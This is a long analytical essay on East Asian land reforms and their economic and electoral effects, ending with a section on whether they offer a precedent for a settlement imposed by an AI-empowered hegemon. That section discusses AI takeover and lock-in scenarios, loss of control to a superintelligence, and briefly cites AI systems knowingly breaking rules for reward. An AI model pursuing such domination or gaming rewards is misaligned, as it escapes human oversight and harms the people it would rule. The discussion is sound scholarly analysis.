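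The two programmes seem to have affected jobs in opposite ways. Where the state sold more public land, a larger share of people stayed in farming and fewer went into manufacturing. Where it bought more private land, more women took factory jobs, mostly in textiles, while men's work hardly changed. But the effect of the private-land programme on employment disappears when Kim and Wang adjust for all the pre-reform differences they can measure. Industry's share of jobs in the average township rose by only 1 or 2 percentage points during the 1950s, while services gained 15. Neither programme had a measurable effect on schooling in its own township, though schooling rose more where neighbouring townships had redistributed more land.

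### Japan: harvests and machines

Kawagoe thought the Japanese reform was a political success but concluded that it had little effect on farm production, because small tenants became small owners and farmed much as before. Ouchi wrote that ownership had given farmers an incentive to produce more, but that small, scattered holdings later held farming back.

In *The Fable of Land Reform*, the Harvard law professor J. Mark Ramseyer argues that productivity grew most slowly where Japan's land reform had transferred the most land, and he blames the loss of credit. Before the reform, a capable farmer with no savings could rent another half hectare from a neighbour. Afterwards he usually had to buy the land, and villagers with savings could no longer invest them in fields for others to farm.

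One objection to the comparison is that heavily reformed areas already differed from the rest before the reform. For example, landlords had owned much more of the paddy than of the orchards, and fruit growing may have had more room to expand in the 1950s. The credit argument also applies poorly to the tenants who bought their fields, because the state lent them the money and inflation wiped out most of the debt. It applies better to farmers who wanted to expand and to young people without land.

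Kitamura says that Kawagoe and Ramseyer both studied the short-run effect. Their studies concentrate on the 1940s and 1950s, before cheap farm machines arrived, and either describe trends or compare Japan's 46 prefectures. Kitamura himself used data on about 2,800 municipalities, and he develops the argument in *Tillers of Prosperity* (2022).

Kitamura relied on small differences in how completely municipalities were reformed, which arose partly because officials had adjusted the one-cho limit on rented land to local farm sizes. In 1950 farmers owned 89 per cent of the land in the average municipality. He asked whether farmers in municipalities where they owned more of the land responded differently when a useful machine became cheap.

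The machine was the power tiller, a small two-wheeled tractor that the farmer walks behind. An American model reached Japan in 1952 but did not cut deeply enough, and Japanese firms spent several years improving on it. In 1959 Honda began selling a tiller for 100,000 yen, while its rivals charged 150,000 to 160,000. Ploughing a paddy had needed strong young men, but with a tiller the women and older people in a family could do it.

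In 1950 and 1955, municipalities with more owner-farmed land had no more tillers than others, after adjusting for farm size, terrain and similar factors. By 1960 they had more, and by 1965 the gap had grown. These municipalities also had a smaller share of people aged 15 to 19. Kitamura got similar results when he compared neighbouring municipalities on opposite sides of a prefectural border, where different limits had applied.

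He reports that an increase of one standard deviation in ownership raised the number of tillers by 792 per cent of its 1950 level. This figure is hard to interpret, because there were hardly any tillers in 1950 and the standard deviation seems to include the change in ownership over time. Across municipalities, one standard deviation of ownership was only 6 percentage points. For a difference of that size, his estimate implies about six extra tillers per thousand farm households, compared with an average of about 40 in 1960 and 80 in 1965.

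The reform as a whole raised the owner-farmed share by about 32 percentage points in the average municipality. If the same relation held over that range, ownership would account for about 31 tillers per thousand households, or half the average for 1960 and 1965. It would also have lowered the share of people aged 15 to 19 by about 0.6 percentage points, from 8 or 9 per cent. These rough extrapolations suggest that ownership had a large effect on machinery and a modest one on migration.

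The migrants were mostly younger sons and daughters, probably because the eldest son usually inherited the farm. Cheap tillers may not fully explain why they left. The gap in the number of young people was already visible in 1960, only a year after Honda's tiller went on sale, so owning land may also have encouraged migration in other ways, such as by raising family incomes.

The difference between output per hectare and output per worker explains much of the disagreement about Japan. Kitamura cites a three-hectare farm in Yamagata that cut its workforce from four to two after buying a tiller. If it produced 300 sacks before and after, its yield stayed at 100 sacks per hectare while output per worker doubled from 75 to 150. A study of harvests would find no benefit, even though two people were free to work elsewhere. Kitamura's 2018 paper shows that farm output per worker in prefectures with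 more and less ownership began to diverge around 1960.

Kitamura's findings on credit point in the opposite direction from Ramseyer's. The effects of ownership were larger where more farmers belonged to agricultural cooperatives, the main lenders. He suggests that owners, unlike tenants, could use their fields as security for loans. The two arguments are compatible, since ownership could help people already on the land to borrow while the restrictions on leasing kept others from getting land.

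Estimates of the effect on the whole economy depend heavily on the model. In 2018 Kitamura put the cumulative gain between 1955 and 1974 at about 12 per cent of Japan's 1974 GDP. In 2022 he estimated that output per worker would have been 1 per cent lower if the pre-war obstacles to investment in farming had remained. That 1 per cent was worth 327 billion yen in 1965, about what the government had spent on the entire reform, measured in 1965 prices. The 2022 estimate also includes the effects of cheap loans and better machines, which removed some of the obstacles.

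### South Korea: a regression and a model

Kim and Lee compared tenancy shares from the late 1930s with the growth in rice yields between 1933 and 1960 across 125 South Korean counties. Tenants had worked 61 per cent of the land in the average county. Yields grew by about 5 points more where the share of tenanted land had been 10 percentage points higher.

This is probably too large to be the effect of reform alone. If the same relation held at every tenancy rate from zero to the average of 61 per cent, ending tenancy would have raised yields by nearly 40 per cent, but Kim and Lee's own model of the reform gives 9 per cent.

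Differences in land quality could explain part of the gap. Landlords owned a larger share of the paddy than of the dry fields, and they may have bought most heavily where rice grew best. Kim and Lee adjust for 1933 yields, but by their estimates these barely predict 1960 yields, which is surprising because good soil usually stays good. The 1933 figures come from a survey of 3,587 households, fewer than 30 per county, and are likely to be inaccurate. If so, adjusting for them would leave much of the difference in land quality uncorrected. The Second World War and the Korean War also took place between 1933 and 1960.

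Kim and Lee simulated an economy in which farmers differ in skill and in how much land they own. Tenants keep half of what they grow and decide how hard to work and whether to send their children to school. Kim and Lee chose the other settings to match Korea in the 1930s, including an average farm of 0.84 hectares and a primary enrolment rate of about 20 per cent. They then imposed the reform, with its three-hectare ceiling and payments to landlords, and let some landlords evade it so that only 62 per cent of the eligible land changed hands.

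Output per hectare rose by 9 per cent because former tenants now kept their whole crop and worked harder. The three-hectare ceiling did little damage, since only 2.2 per cent of farms had been larger than that.

The model assumes that share rents discouraged work, as the theory predicts, so it estimates the reform's effect on productivity without testing the theory. The result also depends on the assumed rent. When Kim and Lee assumed that tenants had kept 80 per cent of the crop, the reform reduced productivity in the model, because tenancy had done little harm and the ceiling still restricted the best farmers. When they assumed 30 per cent, the gain exceeded 9 per cent.

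The 50 per cent figure fits the colonial period. But the Americans capped rents at a third of the crop in October 1945, so where landlords obeyed, tenants were already keeping two-thirds before the act of 1950. The act would then have added less than 9 per cent, and the rent cap would account for some of the gain. The wartime land income tax may have reduced the act's effect further, because a tax that rose with the crop would discourage work in the same way as a share rent.

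In the model, primary enrolment rose from 19.6 to 35.1 per cent and secondary enrolment from 1.8 to 3.8 per cent. These gains account for about a third of the actual increase in primary enrolment by 1960 and 7 per cent of the increase in secondary enrolment. Kim and Lee attribute most of the gain to families that had owned no land, though enrolment also rose among landowning families as a whole.

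| | Landless before the reform | Owned land | Owned land but farmed badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in income | +226% | +16% | −21% |
| Primary enrolment before | 0.4% | 45.6% | 42.0% |
| Primary enrolment after | 21.2% | 54.0% | 32.6% |

The 226 per cent is much too high for the early years. By Shin's figures, land payments and taxes in those years left buyers with less than they had kept as tenants. They could not have paid for school out of higher incomes until the land payments ended.

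The county figures show a weaker link with schooling. Where the tenancy share was 10 points higher, primary enrolment rose by only 0.3 to 1 point more, and the statistical evidence for even this difference is weak. At the average tenancy share of 61 per cent, the highest estimate implies a rise of about 6 points, whereas average enrolment rose by 39 points between 1938 and 1955. South Korea also made primary education compulsory, which would have raised enrolment whether or not parents owned land. Secondary enrolment after the reform was higher in counties that had had more tenancy, but no county figures exist from before the reform.

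### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Wang, public land | About 250 Taiwanese townships, 1950–61 | Rice yields up 6.1 per cent |
| Kim and Wang, private land | The same townships | No measurable effect on yields |
| *The Fable of Land Reform* | Areas of Japan with more and less reform | Slower productivity growth where reform went furthest |
| Kitamura | About 2,800 Japanese municipalities, 1950–65 | More power tillers and fewer young people |
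| Kim and Lee, regression | 125 South Korean counties, 1933–60 | Yield growth 5 points higher for each 10 points of tenancy |
| Kim and Lee, model | Simulated economy before and after reform | Output per hectare up 9 per cent |

Some of these results differ because the reforms removed different obstacles. Taiwan's public sales let farmers stop growing sugar, Korea's reform ended share rents, and Japan's gave farmers a reason to buy machines once cheap ones were available. The 1949 leases had already dealt with most of the obstacles that Taiwan's private sales addressed.

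The results also depend on the period studied. The restrictions on selling and renting land did little harm while families worked by hand, but much more once tractors favoured larger farms, so a study that stops in 1960 will show better results than one that continues to 2000. Kitamura accepts that the restrictions may have harmed Japanese farming in the long run, although his own results for the 1960s are favourable.

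Kim and Wang's estimate for the public land is probably the most reliable, because they had a credible source of variation and the farmers' change of crop explains the result. It is also the estimate least connected to the traditional argument about tenants' incentives.

### What is left of the "miracle"

In the popular account, land reform was the foundation of East Asia's rapid growth because small owners raised their yields, which fed the cities, earned foreign currency and created customers for new factories. Taiwan has been the favourite example, and Kim and Wang note that the journalist Joe Studwell called its reform "the one to beat".

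The claim about yields is the weakest part of this account. Rice covered about half of Taiwan's cropland in 1951. If farming produced about a third of national income, a 6.1 per cent rise in rice yields would have added roughly 1 per cent to national income, while the economy doubled in size. Even allowing for the extra land under rice, the gain was too small to have been a main cause of the growth. Japan was already an industrial country before the war, so it did not need land reform to become one.

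The claim about factory workers is only a little stronger. About half of Taiwan's manufacturing output came from rural areas in 1971, which some scholars credit to the reform. Kim and Wang found that the private sales moved some women into textiles but had little lasting effect on the number of factories in a township. In Japan, ownership seems to have helped young people leave the farm by speeding up mechanisation. But the demand for their labour came from the cities, and they would have had reason to leave even if their parents had remained tenants.

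Land reform may have had other, national benefits that comparisons between townships or counties cannot detect. Taiwan's extra rice may have earned foreign currency to buy machinery in the 1950s. The economist Dani Rodrik has argued that equal societies face less pressure to adopt policies that enrich a few at the expense of growth, and land reform made all three places more equal. Both arguments are plausible, but the fact that a handful of countries reformed their land and then grew rich does not prove them. Hong Kong and Singapore grew just as fast with almost no farmland to redistribute.

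Kim and Wang think the political effects may have mattered most. They suggest that the KMT might not have survived in Taiwan without the rural support it won through land reform, and that the island could have had a communist government or one led by the Taiwanese.

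## Testing whether the reforms won political support

Ladejinsky had predicted that new owners would defend the existing order. Chiang and colleagues tested this for Japan and Taiwan by comparing later votes in places where many families had received land with votes in places where few had. The argument about South Korea is over how farmers behaved when the North invaded in June 1950.

### Japan's election of 1955

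Japan's two main conservative parties, the Liberals and the Democrats, competed against each other in the general election of February 1955 before merging that November. Chiang and colleagues chose this election because it was the first after the reform with complete results for each village. They matched the results with reform records and the 1947 census for 6,408 villages, towns and cities. Japan had merged many villages by then, and where a merger had split a village, the researchers divided its households and votes in proportion to land area.

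In the average locality, 49.1 per cent of households had received land, with a standard deviation of 24.5 percentage points. The study compared localities in the same prefecture and adjusted for population, density, sex ratio, and whether the place was a village, town or city. Where the share of households that had received land was one standard deviation higher, the conservatives' share of the vote was 1.67 percentage points higher.

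Chiang and colleagues also adjusted for each party's vote in April 1947, because places that received a lot of land might already have been conservative. The conservatives' gain fell only to 1.47 points, and the Socialists' loss was 1.52. The 1947 votes explained a good deal of the 1955 result, so if older loyalties had produced the link between land reform and voting, the adjustment should have weakened it much more.

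The reform had already begun by the 1947 election, however. The second land law had passed six months earlier, and farmers had elected the village commissions in December 1946. Some tenants may have changed their vote because they expected land, in which case the adjustment hides part of the effect.

A more serious problem is that the study measures recipients as a share of all households instead of farm households. A place could have few recipients because few of its farmers had been tenants or because few of its people farmed. The distinction between villages, towns and cities partly captures how much of the population farmed, but the listed adjustments do not include that share, although the census recorded it. If farmers of every kind moved to the right between 1947 and 1955, perhaps because conservative governments supported the price of rice, the estimated effect of land reform would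 include part of that shift.

Chiang and colleagues also used the share of flat land in each locality as an instrumental variable. Flat land was better for farming, so it had attracted larger owners and more tenants, and more families there later received land. The method works only if flat land did not affect the 1955 vote in any other way.

| Method | Conservative vote, for one standard deviation more recipients | Socialist vote, for the same | Conservative vote, whole reform |
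|---|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | +1.7 points | −1.8 | +3.3 |
| Adjusted for 1947 votes | +1.5 | −1.5 | +2.9 |
| Flat land as instrument | +6.0 | −4.3 | +12.0 |
| The same, adjusted for coast, rivers and rainfall | +8.6 | −6.2 | +17.2 |

The last column multiplies each estimate by the average share of recipients. This assumes that the first families to receive land in a village affected the vote as much as the last.

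Chiang and colleagues call the instrumental estimates "somewhat larger", but these are four to six times the estimate adjusted for 1947 votes. Errors in the figures for merged villages could have made the estimate from the simple comparison too small. But flat places differed from hilly ones in their crops, roads and distance from cities. Adjusting for coast, rivers and rainfall raised the estimate by over 40 per cent, which suggests that geography affected votes in several ways. The largest estimate also exceeds the conservatives' entire gain in the average locality, from 55.7 per cent of the vote in 1947 to 68.8 in 1955. An effect of about three points is therefore more plausible.

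On any of these figures, the reform increased the conservatives' vote share, but they would have won most of the vote in the average locality without it.

The study provides less evidence about the Communists, the party that worried the Americans most. They averaged only 1 per cent of the vote in 1955, and the simple comparison showed almost no effect on their vote. They had won nearly 10 per cent nationally in January 1949, when the state had already resold much of the land. They lost all their seats in 1952 after turning to armed struggle, which explains their collapse better than land reform does.

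### Tenants' sons

A 1955 survey of 2,014 Japanese men recorded each man's preferred party and his father's main occupation. Chiang and colleagues compared tenants' sons aged 20 to 45 with other men of that age, excluding landlords' sons. Tenants' sons were 6.1 percentage points more likely to prefer a conservative party and 5.4 points less likely to prefer the Socialists. In the whole group, 35.6 per cent preferred a conservative party.

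When the study also left out the sons of owner-farmers, the gaps grew to 10.8 and 8.4 points. Some owner-farmers had rented extra land and bought it in the reform, so their sons benefited too, which would explain the change. But with those sons left out, the study compares tenants' sons with men from families that did not farm, and farm families may have leaned right whether or not they received land.

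The survey did not ask whether the father had received land or what the son had thought before the reform. But the result is more persuasive because tenant unions had often supported the left before the war, so without the reform one might have expected tenants' sons to prefer the Socialists.

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the reform's effects passed from one generation to the next. But the survey took place only about six years after most transfers were complete, and a son whose father had died before 1947 could have received the land himself. The survey is therefore better evidence that the reform affected whole families than that its effects lasted.

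### Votes for the KMT, 1972–1980

For Taiwan, Chiang and colleagues used the 1972 elections for county heads and the legislature, the 1975 legislative election and the 1980 election to the National Assembly. The KMT still banned real opposition parties, so its only serious opponents were independents with little money. The party monitored the campaigns and often manipulated them. There were no results from before 1953 to adjust for, and the first of these elections took place 19 years after the reform.

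Taiwan's records, unlike Japan's, count the families who lost land as well as those who gained it. In the average township, 18.0 per cent of households had received land and 9.6 per cent had lost some. Each extra percentage point of recipients was associated with a KMT vote share 0.51 points higher, and each extra point of losers with a share 0.71 points lower. This helps answer the objection that reformed townships favoured the KMT simply because they were more rural, since a general rural preference for the party would not explain its lower share where more families had lost land.

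In the average township, the recipients added about 9.2 points to the KMT's vote and the losers took away 6.8, a net gain of 2.4 points when the party was winning about half the vote. Chiang and colleagues could not distinguish this net gain from zero. Their instrumental-variable estimates, which use flat land and the 1950 share of tenant households as instruments, give a net gain of about 2.8 points, or 1.2 after adjusting for coast, rivers and rainfall. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the reform strengthened the KMT's electoral support, which is true among the recipients, but the effect on the party's total vote is uncertain.

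The estimates of the separate effects may be too large. If only recipients changed their votes, the estimates imply that the reform led half of them to vote for the KMT two decades later, compared with six in a hundred in Japan. Recipients' neighbours may have followed their example, which would help explain the size of the effects. But the townships where the state bought the most private land also had more industry and better transport, and both could have affected votes in the 1970s.

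The measure of support may also partly reflect turnout. In the 1972 elections for county heads, the KMT's average share of the vote where it had no opponent was 61.5 per cent, although an unopposed party should win every valid vote. The figure may therefore be a share of registered voters. Leaving out uncontested townships gave similar estimates, but the effect of losing land was no longer statistically significant in the simple comparison.

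### Gratitude, markets and stability

Chiang and colleagues consider three reasons why receiving land might have moved voters towards these parties.

Recipients might have supported the reformers out of gratitude. In Taiwan the KMT had carried out the reform alone, so grateful farmers knew which party to thank. In Japan several parties could claim credit. The Socialist leader Tetsu Katayama headed the coalition cabinet when the transfers began in 1947, and Hiroo Wada, whom Ladejinsky considered the reform's real architect, became a leading Socialist. If farmers had voted out of gratitude, the Socialists should have gained, but they lost votes.

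This argument is weaker than it looks, because Katayama's cabinet lasted less than ten months and included the Democrats. The conservative Shigeru Yoshida was prime minister when the second land law passed, and again from October 1948, while the state was still transferring land. His government also made the new ownership permanent in 1952. Farmers who credited the government in office when they received title could easily have credited Yoshida's.

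Owning land might instead have made people favour free markets. Studies of land titles in Mexico and Argentina had found this, and K-Developedia similarly claims that property rights for farmers nurtured a capitalist society in South Korea. Chiang and colleagues tested this idea with Taiwanese opinion surveys from 1984, 1990 and 1992, which asked whether everyone benefits when the rich earn more and whether company profits are the best way to raise living standards. People in townships with more recipients were no more likely to agree.

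Chiang and colleagues favour the third explanation, that new owners wanted political stability because it protected their land, and therefore supported whoever was in power. The same surveys included a question on whether "the existence of opposition parties makes politics chaotic". They report more agreement in townships with more recipients and less in townships with more losers, with stronger effects among people over 50, who remembered the reform. A question about whether groups with different opinions threatened local stability gave a weaker result.

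The paper describes a scale on which 1 means strong agreement and 4 strong disagreement, and the average answers it reports, 2.15 and 2.74, fit a four-point scale. On that scale, the positive figures for recipients would mean that they disagreed more, the opposite of the paper's conclusion. The most likely explanation is that Chiang and colleagues reversed the scale without saying so. People over 50 also scored higher on the question about opposition parties, which fits a reversed scale because older Taiwanese were probably more suspicious of the opposition. The conclusion still depends on a reversal that the paper does not describe.

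Even if the signs are right, the surveys came more than thirty years after the reform and recorded the views of everyone in a township. People who supported the KMT for other reasons may have learned from the party to distrust the opposition. For Japan, the main support for the stability explanation is the sociologist Ronald Dore's 1958 observation that the reform had relieved farmers' sense of injustice and made them more conservative. The explanation fits what is known about both countries, but the evidence does not rule out gratitude in either.

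### Did land keep South Korean farmers loyal?

North Korean troops took Seoul three days after invading on 25 June 1950, and held most of the south until late September. They redistributed land there for free, as the North had done at home in 1946. There was no general peasant uprising in their support, and a common explanation is that southern farmers already had land. Whether this is right depends partly on how far the South's reform had gone by June.

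The South Korean government had begun work on land reform only eleven weeks before the invasion. In October 1950, Everett Drumright, the senior American diplomat in Seoul, cabled Washington that tenants who had planted rice that spring were "in process" of becoming owners, and that the government had assured them they could make the first payment from the 1950 crop (Drumright, 1950, *The Chargé in Korea (Drumright) to the Secretary of State*). The British foreign secretary, Herbert Morrison, told Parliament much the same in April 1951 (Hansard, 1951).

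Records from the township of Sangbuk, near Ulsan in the south-east, show that officials sent out notices from 9 April, heard objections from late April and had largely finished allocating the land when the war began (하 2007, *울주군 상북면 농지개혁 연구*). The officials distributed about three-quarters of the land still under tenancy.

*Agrarian Reform Activities in the Republic of Korea*, a 1964 study by the Special Operations Research Office for the US Army, claims instead that only the outbreak of war made the government act. The Sangbuk records contradict this, and the study is unreliable on other details. It says that farmers paid 125 per cent of a year's crop for their land, which was the price in the bill that the government had sent back in 1949. Even so, by June 1950 farmers had usually received only a notice and a promise, and few, if any, can have had a registered title from the republic's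 own reform.

The better argument for the loyalty claim is that many tenants had become owners before the 1950 act. By June 1949 rented land had fallen to about 831,000 chongbo, or 40 per cent of the south's farmland. In Sangbuk the rented share fell from 63 per cent in 1939 to 15 per cent in 1949 because landlords were selling. Drumright reports that in the areas the North occupied, 60 per cent of farmers already owned their land and 40 per cent were tenants, though he probably applied the national shares of farmland to farmers. If owning land made farmers loyal, landlords' sales in fear of reform probably contributed more than the act did.

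Drumright saw no sign that most southern farmers had welcomed the northern programme. It gave them only the right to use the land, and the state would take 27 per cent of the crop from paddy and 23 per cent from dry fields, often with extra levies. An owner-cultivator therefore became, in effect, a tenant of the state. A tenant, however, had reason to prefer the northern terms if he trusted them to last. On a hectare of paddy yielding 100 sacks, he would owe the northern state 27 sacks and nothing for the land, whereas he owed the southern government 30 sacks a year for five years, plus taxes.

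The cable was a preliminary report by an embassy that supported the southern reform. Farmers were questioned a few weeks after the southern government had returned and begun punishing people accused of helping the enemy, so few would have praised the communists. Drumright did record some facts that were awkward for the South, including farmers' complaints that its reform was slow. He also wrote that the communists had found sympathisers to take over confiscated farms, and that most of them fled to the mountains when the northern army retreated.

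Halliday and Cumings (1988), who are more sympathetic to the North, read the same months differently. They write in *Korea* that the North was also fighting a political war over land reform and local people's committees, and that this was in some sense a people's war. But 김 (2007), who studied the two newspapers that the North published in the occupied south, concludes in *한국전쟁 기간 북한의 대남한 언론활동* that most residents distrusted them and were tired of the propaganda. Distrust of the newspapers, however, does not show what farmers thought of free land.

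There are also other reasons why farmers might not have risen. According to *해방과 전쟁, 그리고 전쟁 이후의 농민운동* (장, 2010), a history of the Korean farmers' movement, protests over land and grain collection spread rapidly after 1945, but the American crackdown and the left's turn to guerrilla war cut the movement off from ordinary farmers. The national farmers' union had disappeared by the end of the Korean War. In the summer of 1950 the southern government also killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps more than 100,000, whom it had registered as former leftists. Many of those most likely to support the North were dead, in prison or in hiding.

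Sangbuk cannot settle the question because the North never captured that corner of the country. A proper test would compare occupied townships that had finished distributing land with those that had not. Without that comparison, it is reasonable to think that owning land weakened the North's appeal, but not that it explains why the countryside stayed quiet.

Rhee put the northern farmers' loyalty at risk when his side briefly held much of the North that autumn. On 23 October he announced that they must return their land to its former owners. The government would then buy it from the owners and sell it to the farmers, who had received it free four years earlier. Drumright reported that most southern officials did not want the old landlords to get the land back but thought it fair to pay them for it. Chinese intervention ended the plan.

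### The governments that gained

Japan's conservatives governed without interruption from their merger in 1955 until 1993. They won contested elections in which the Socialists and Communists could campaign. Land reform was one of several reasons for their success. Others were that rural districts had more seats per voter than cities and that the government bought farmers' rice at supported prices.

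Taiwan's farmers could not have voted the KMT out in the 1970s, so a gain or loss of two points had little effect on who ruled, and their acquiescence mattered more. After the massacre of 1947, the KMT executed or imprisoned many local leaders, scholars and ordinary citizens, and it kept martial law until 1987. If new owners came to see opposition as a threat to their land, as Chiang and colleagues argue, the reform made this repression easier to sustain. It may also have helped the KMT avoid a rural revolt without further killing, but election results cannot show whether farmers would have revolted without the reform.

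Kim identifies two American aims in South Korea, stopping communism and preparing the country for democracy, and the reform did more for the first. Fields calls the reform probably the most important legacy of Rhee's administration, but Rhee's government also controlled farmers' access to fertiliser. The Special Operations Research Office describes how farmers had to collect a fertiliser ration card from the township office at least twice a year. The financial associations that distributed the fertiliser, and bought grain for the government below the market price, were also used to apply political pressure. Votes for Rhee's party may therefore have reflected gratitude for land, worry about fertiliser, or both.

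Cho Bong-am, whose ministry had drafted the republic's first land reform bill, ran against Rhee for president in 1956 and won about 30 per cent of the vote. The government arrested him on charges of spying for North Korea and hanged him in 1959. South Korea's Supreme Court cleared him in 2011. Students and city crowds led the protests over a rigged election that forced Rhee to resign in April 1960, and villagers took little part.

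## Whether the reforms are a precedent for a settlement imposed through advanced AI

General MacArthur's headquarters could reject a law that Japan's parliament had passed, and no Japanese authority could overrule it. Some writers on artificial intelligence think advanced AI could give one government, company or alliance similar power to impose terms on the rest of the world. The land reforms might look like a hopeful precedent, because an outside power used its strength to help poor families at the expense of richer ones.

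Writers on AI have seldom discussed the reforms, so there is no standard argument for treating them as a precedent. The closest thing to one is a blog post, Third Bit's *Land to the Landless* (2026), which describes all three reforms as imposed from outside and ends by comparing arguments against land reform with those made by large technology companies. But the post is about breaking up monopolies and does not discuss a dominant AI power.

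### How one power could come to dominate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as a skilled person, and superintelligence is AI that does it far better. Once AI systems can do AI research, each generation could help build the next one faster, so a lead of a few months might grow until no rival could catch up. The philosopher William MacAskill (*Persistent Path-Dependence*, Forethought, 2025) expects this to leave one country or alliance far more powerful than all the others, though he says the dominant power could also be a company or a world government.

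*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes in every area of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to gaining one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes between a weapon that could wreck a rival's infrastructure, such as an AI-designed cyberweapon, and a "strategic monopoly" that would also neutralize the rival's nuclear deterrent. Only a state with a strategic monopoly could dictate terms to other nuclear powers.

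Experts disagree about whether any state could gain enough power through AI to impose a settlement. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe fears that AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. They also report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could work even against a superintelligence, and that others think spies would soon erase any lead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists "not much" among the things that might happen after someone builds AGI, because competitors could catch up and the practical effects could come slowly.

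According to *Will There Be an AI Hegemon?*, a ten-year transition to superintelligence would be much less likely to produce a hegemon than a faster one, because threatened states would have time to form alliances, as they did against Napoleon and imperial Japan.

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online essay, puts the chance that one country comes to dominate without a catastrophe at about 17 per cent, a lasting balance among several countries at 25 per cent, and human extinction or disempowerment at 58 per cent. These are one person's rough guesses, but they show that someone can take the scenario seriously and still think dominance by one country the least likely result.

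### Terms that AI systems enforce

MacAskill explains how a hegemon could make its terms permanent. It would train an AGI to understand a constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. It would build every military and police AI to obey the constitution and to watch for anyone making AIs that did not. It would store copies of the AGI in several places and occasionally restart the original to check that later versions had not drifted. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

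The argument comes from Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), in which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman attribute the fall of past governments to foreign invasion, the deaths of leaders, new technologies that favoured new values, and soldiers changing sides. A world hegemon would have no foreign rivals, AI systems need not age, and a regime that relied on loyal machines would not face defecting soldiers. They conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years. They claim only that this is feasible, and they are least sure that anyone can give AI systems stable goals.

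They define lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. By this definition, a settlement can be locked in even if its rulers could change it, as long as they almost certainly never will.

### The argument in four premises

The case for the land reforms as a precedent would run as follows:

1. An outsider with no ties to the local elite can break up an entrenched order without a revolution.
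2. A hegemon with advanced AI would have that independence, and the power to use it.
3. It would have a reason to spread wealth widely.
4. The result would last, but people could still correct its mistakes.

The argument needs all four claims. The land reforms can directly test only the one about outsiders. Their relevance to the other three depends on what made an outsider willing and able to act in the 1940s, and on whether a hegemon would be in the same position.

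### Breaking an old order from outside

Japan is the strongest evidence for the claim about outsiders, because SCAP obtained a far lower limit on rented land than the Japanese cabinet would accept. Taiwan is also evidence for it if the KMT counts as an outsider. South Korea is weaker evidence, because Koreans wrote most of their own reform.

The outsiders avoided a revolution, but their reforms followed violence. Japan had just lost a war, and the KMT had killed thousands of Taiwanese two years before it capped rents. Landlords gave way quietly because they knew what the rulers' troops could do. A hegemon would need a similar reputation, which it could get from a war or perhaps from a convincing demonstration of its weapons.

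Land reform can also be achieved without an outsider. In the Indian state of Kerala, according to Third Bit, the Communist Party won the 1957 election on a platform that included land reform. The central government dismissed the party from office before it could finish. The party later returned to power and in 1969 passed an act that abolished tenancy and limited how much land a person could own. Landlords fought the act in court and delayed it for years. Reform therefore took far longer in Kerala than in Japan, but Kerala's landlords had full political rights throughout, and its voters could have removed the reformers.

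Guatemala is a more serious problem for the argument. Its president, Jacobo Árbenz, began a land reform in 1952 that took land from the United Fruit Company, an American firm. In 1954 a CIA-backed coup ended the programme and restored the company's land. Washington had also come to regard Árbenz as too close to the communists, so the company's losses were not its only motive. But the United States had forced a much more thorough reform on Japan eight years before the coup, and the contrast suggests that an outsider's independence depends on whose property is at stake. Americans owned very little Japanese farmland, so SCAP could redistribute it with little loss to American owners.

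### A hegemon that is also the largest owner

If SCAP had owned half of Japan's rented land in 1945 and used the rent to pay its troops, it would have had the same legal power over the Diet, but it probably would not have pushed as hard for the one-cho limit.

Events in Korea and Taiwan support this guess. The US military government in Korea, which collected the rent on the former Japanese land, was slow to sell it. Taiwan's state sugar company kept large estates while the KMT made small joint owners sell.

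An AI hegemon would be in this position from the start, because the assets that made it powerful would also be the ones worth sharing. Five companies now control about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?*, an essay by Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. If one of those companies became the hegemon, it would have to expropriate its own assets. A government hegemon would depend on such companies for its weapons, revenue and much of its administration.

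A hegemon might still behave like SCAP abroad, because it would have no ties to most foreign elites and could break up their land, banks or media companies without losing much itself. But Third Bit notes that American politicians would have called Japan's reform socialism if anyone had tried it at home. The historical record gives some reason to expect a hegemon to redistribute other people's property, but much less to expect it to share its own.

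The most independent outsider would be the AI itself. Rendall and colleagues warn that people could lose control of a superintelligence, which would then rule in place of any state. It would owe nothing to landlords, shareholders or voters, but also nothing to the people a reform was meant to help. It could harm those people without hostility, by using resources they needed. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get rewards in training.

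### Removing the rival

The governments of Taiwan and South Korea pursued land reform because they feared communism, and SCAP pursued it in Japan because it feared a revival of militarism. Judging by its record on the mainland, the KMT would probably have left most landlords alone if it had won the civil war.

A secure hegemon would have neither kind of fear. Its only remaining danger would be rebellion, which it could deal with using fewer resources than it would need to win people's loyalty. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else, and could watch its opponents as closely as it needed to. Ladejinsky warned governments that peasants would take the land if nobody gave it to them, but that warning would not apply to such a hegemon.

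The strongest reply is that generosity would require little sacrifice. Land reform was painful because every field a tenant gained came from a landlord. If AI made the world economy a hundred times larger, a hegemon could give away as much as the whole world produces today and keep 99 per cent of output. It could even compensate the old elites in full, which none of the three reforms came close to doing.

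This reply shows that a hegemon of ordinary decency would probably share something, but not that the hegemon would be decent. MacAskill thinks people who win absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. Even a kind hegemon might prefer to give people an allowance it could stop at any time. The land reforms gave tenants legal title, which Japan's government could not have taken back without paying them.

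### Removing the officials and the farmers

SCAP could not have carried out Japan's reform without the agriculture ministry and the village commissions, and Taiwan's government needed tens of thousands of staff for its own.

A hegemon with capable AI would not need any of them. Such AI would have removed some of the reforms' worst faults. AI systems with satellite images and complete records could have finished South Korea's land survey in days, before landlords had time to sell, and checked every claim that a field belonged to a family tomb.

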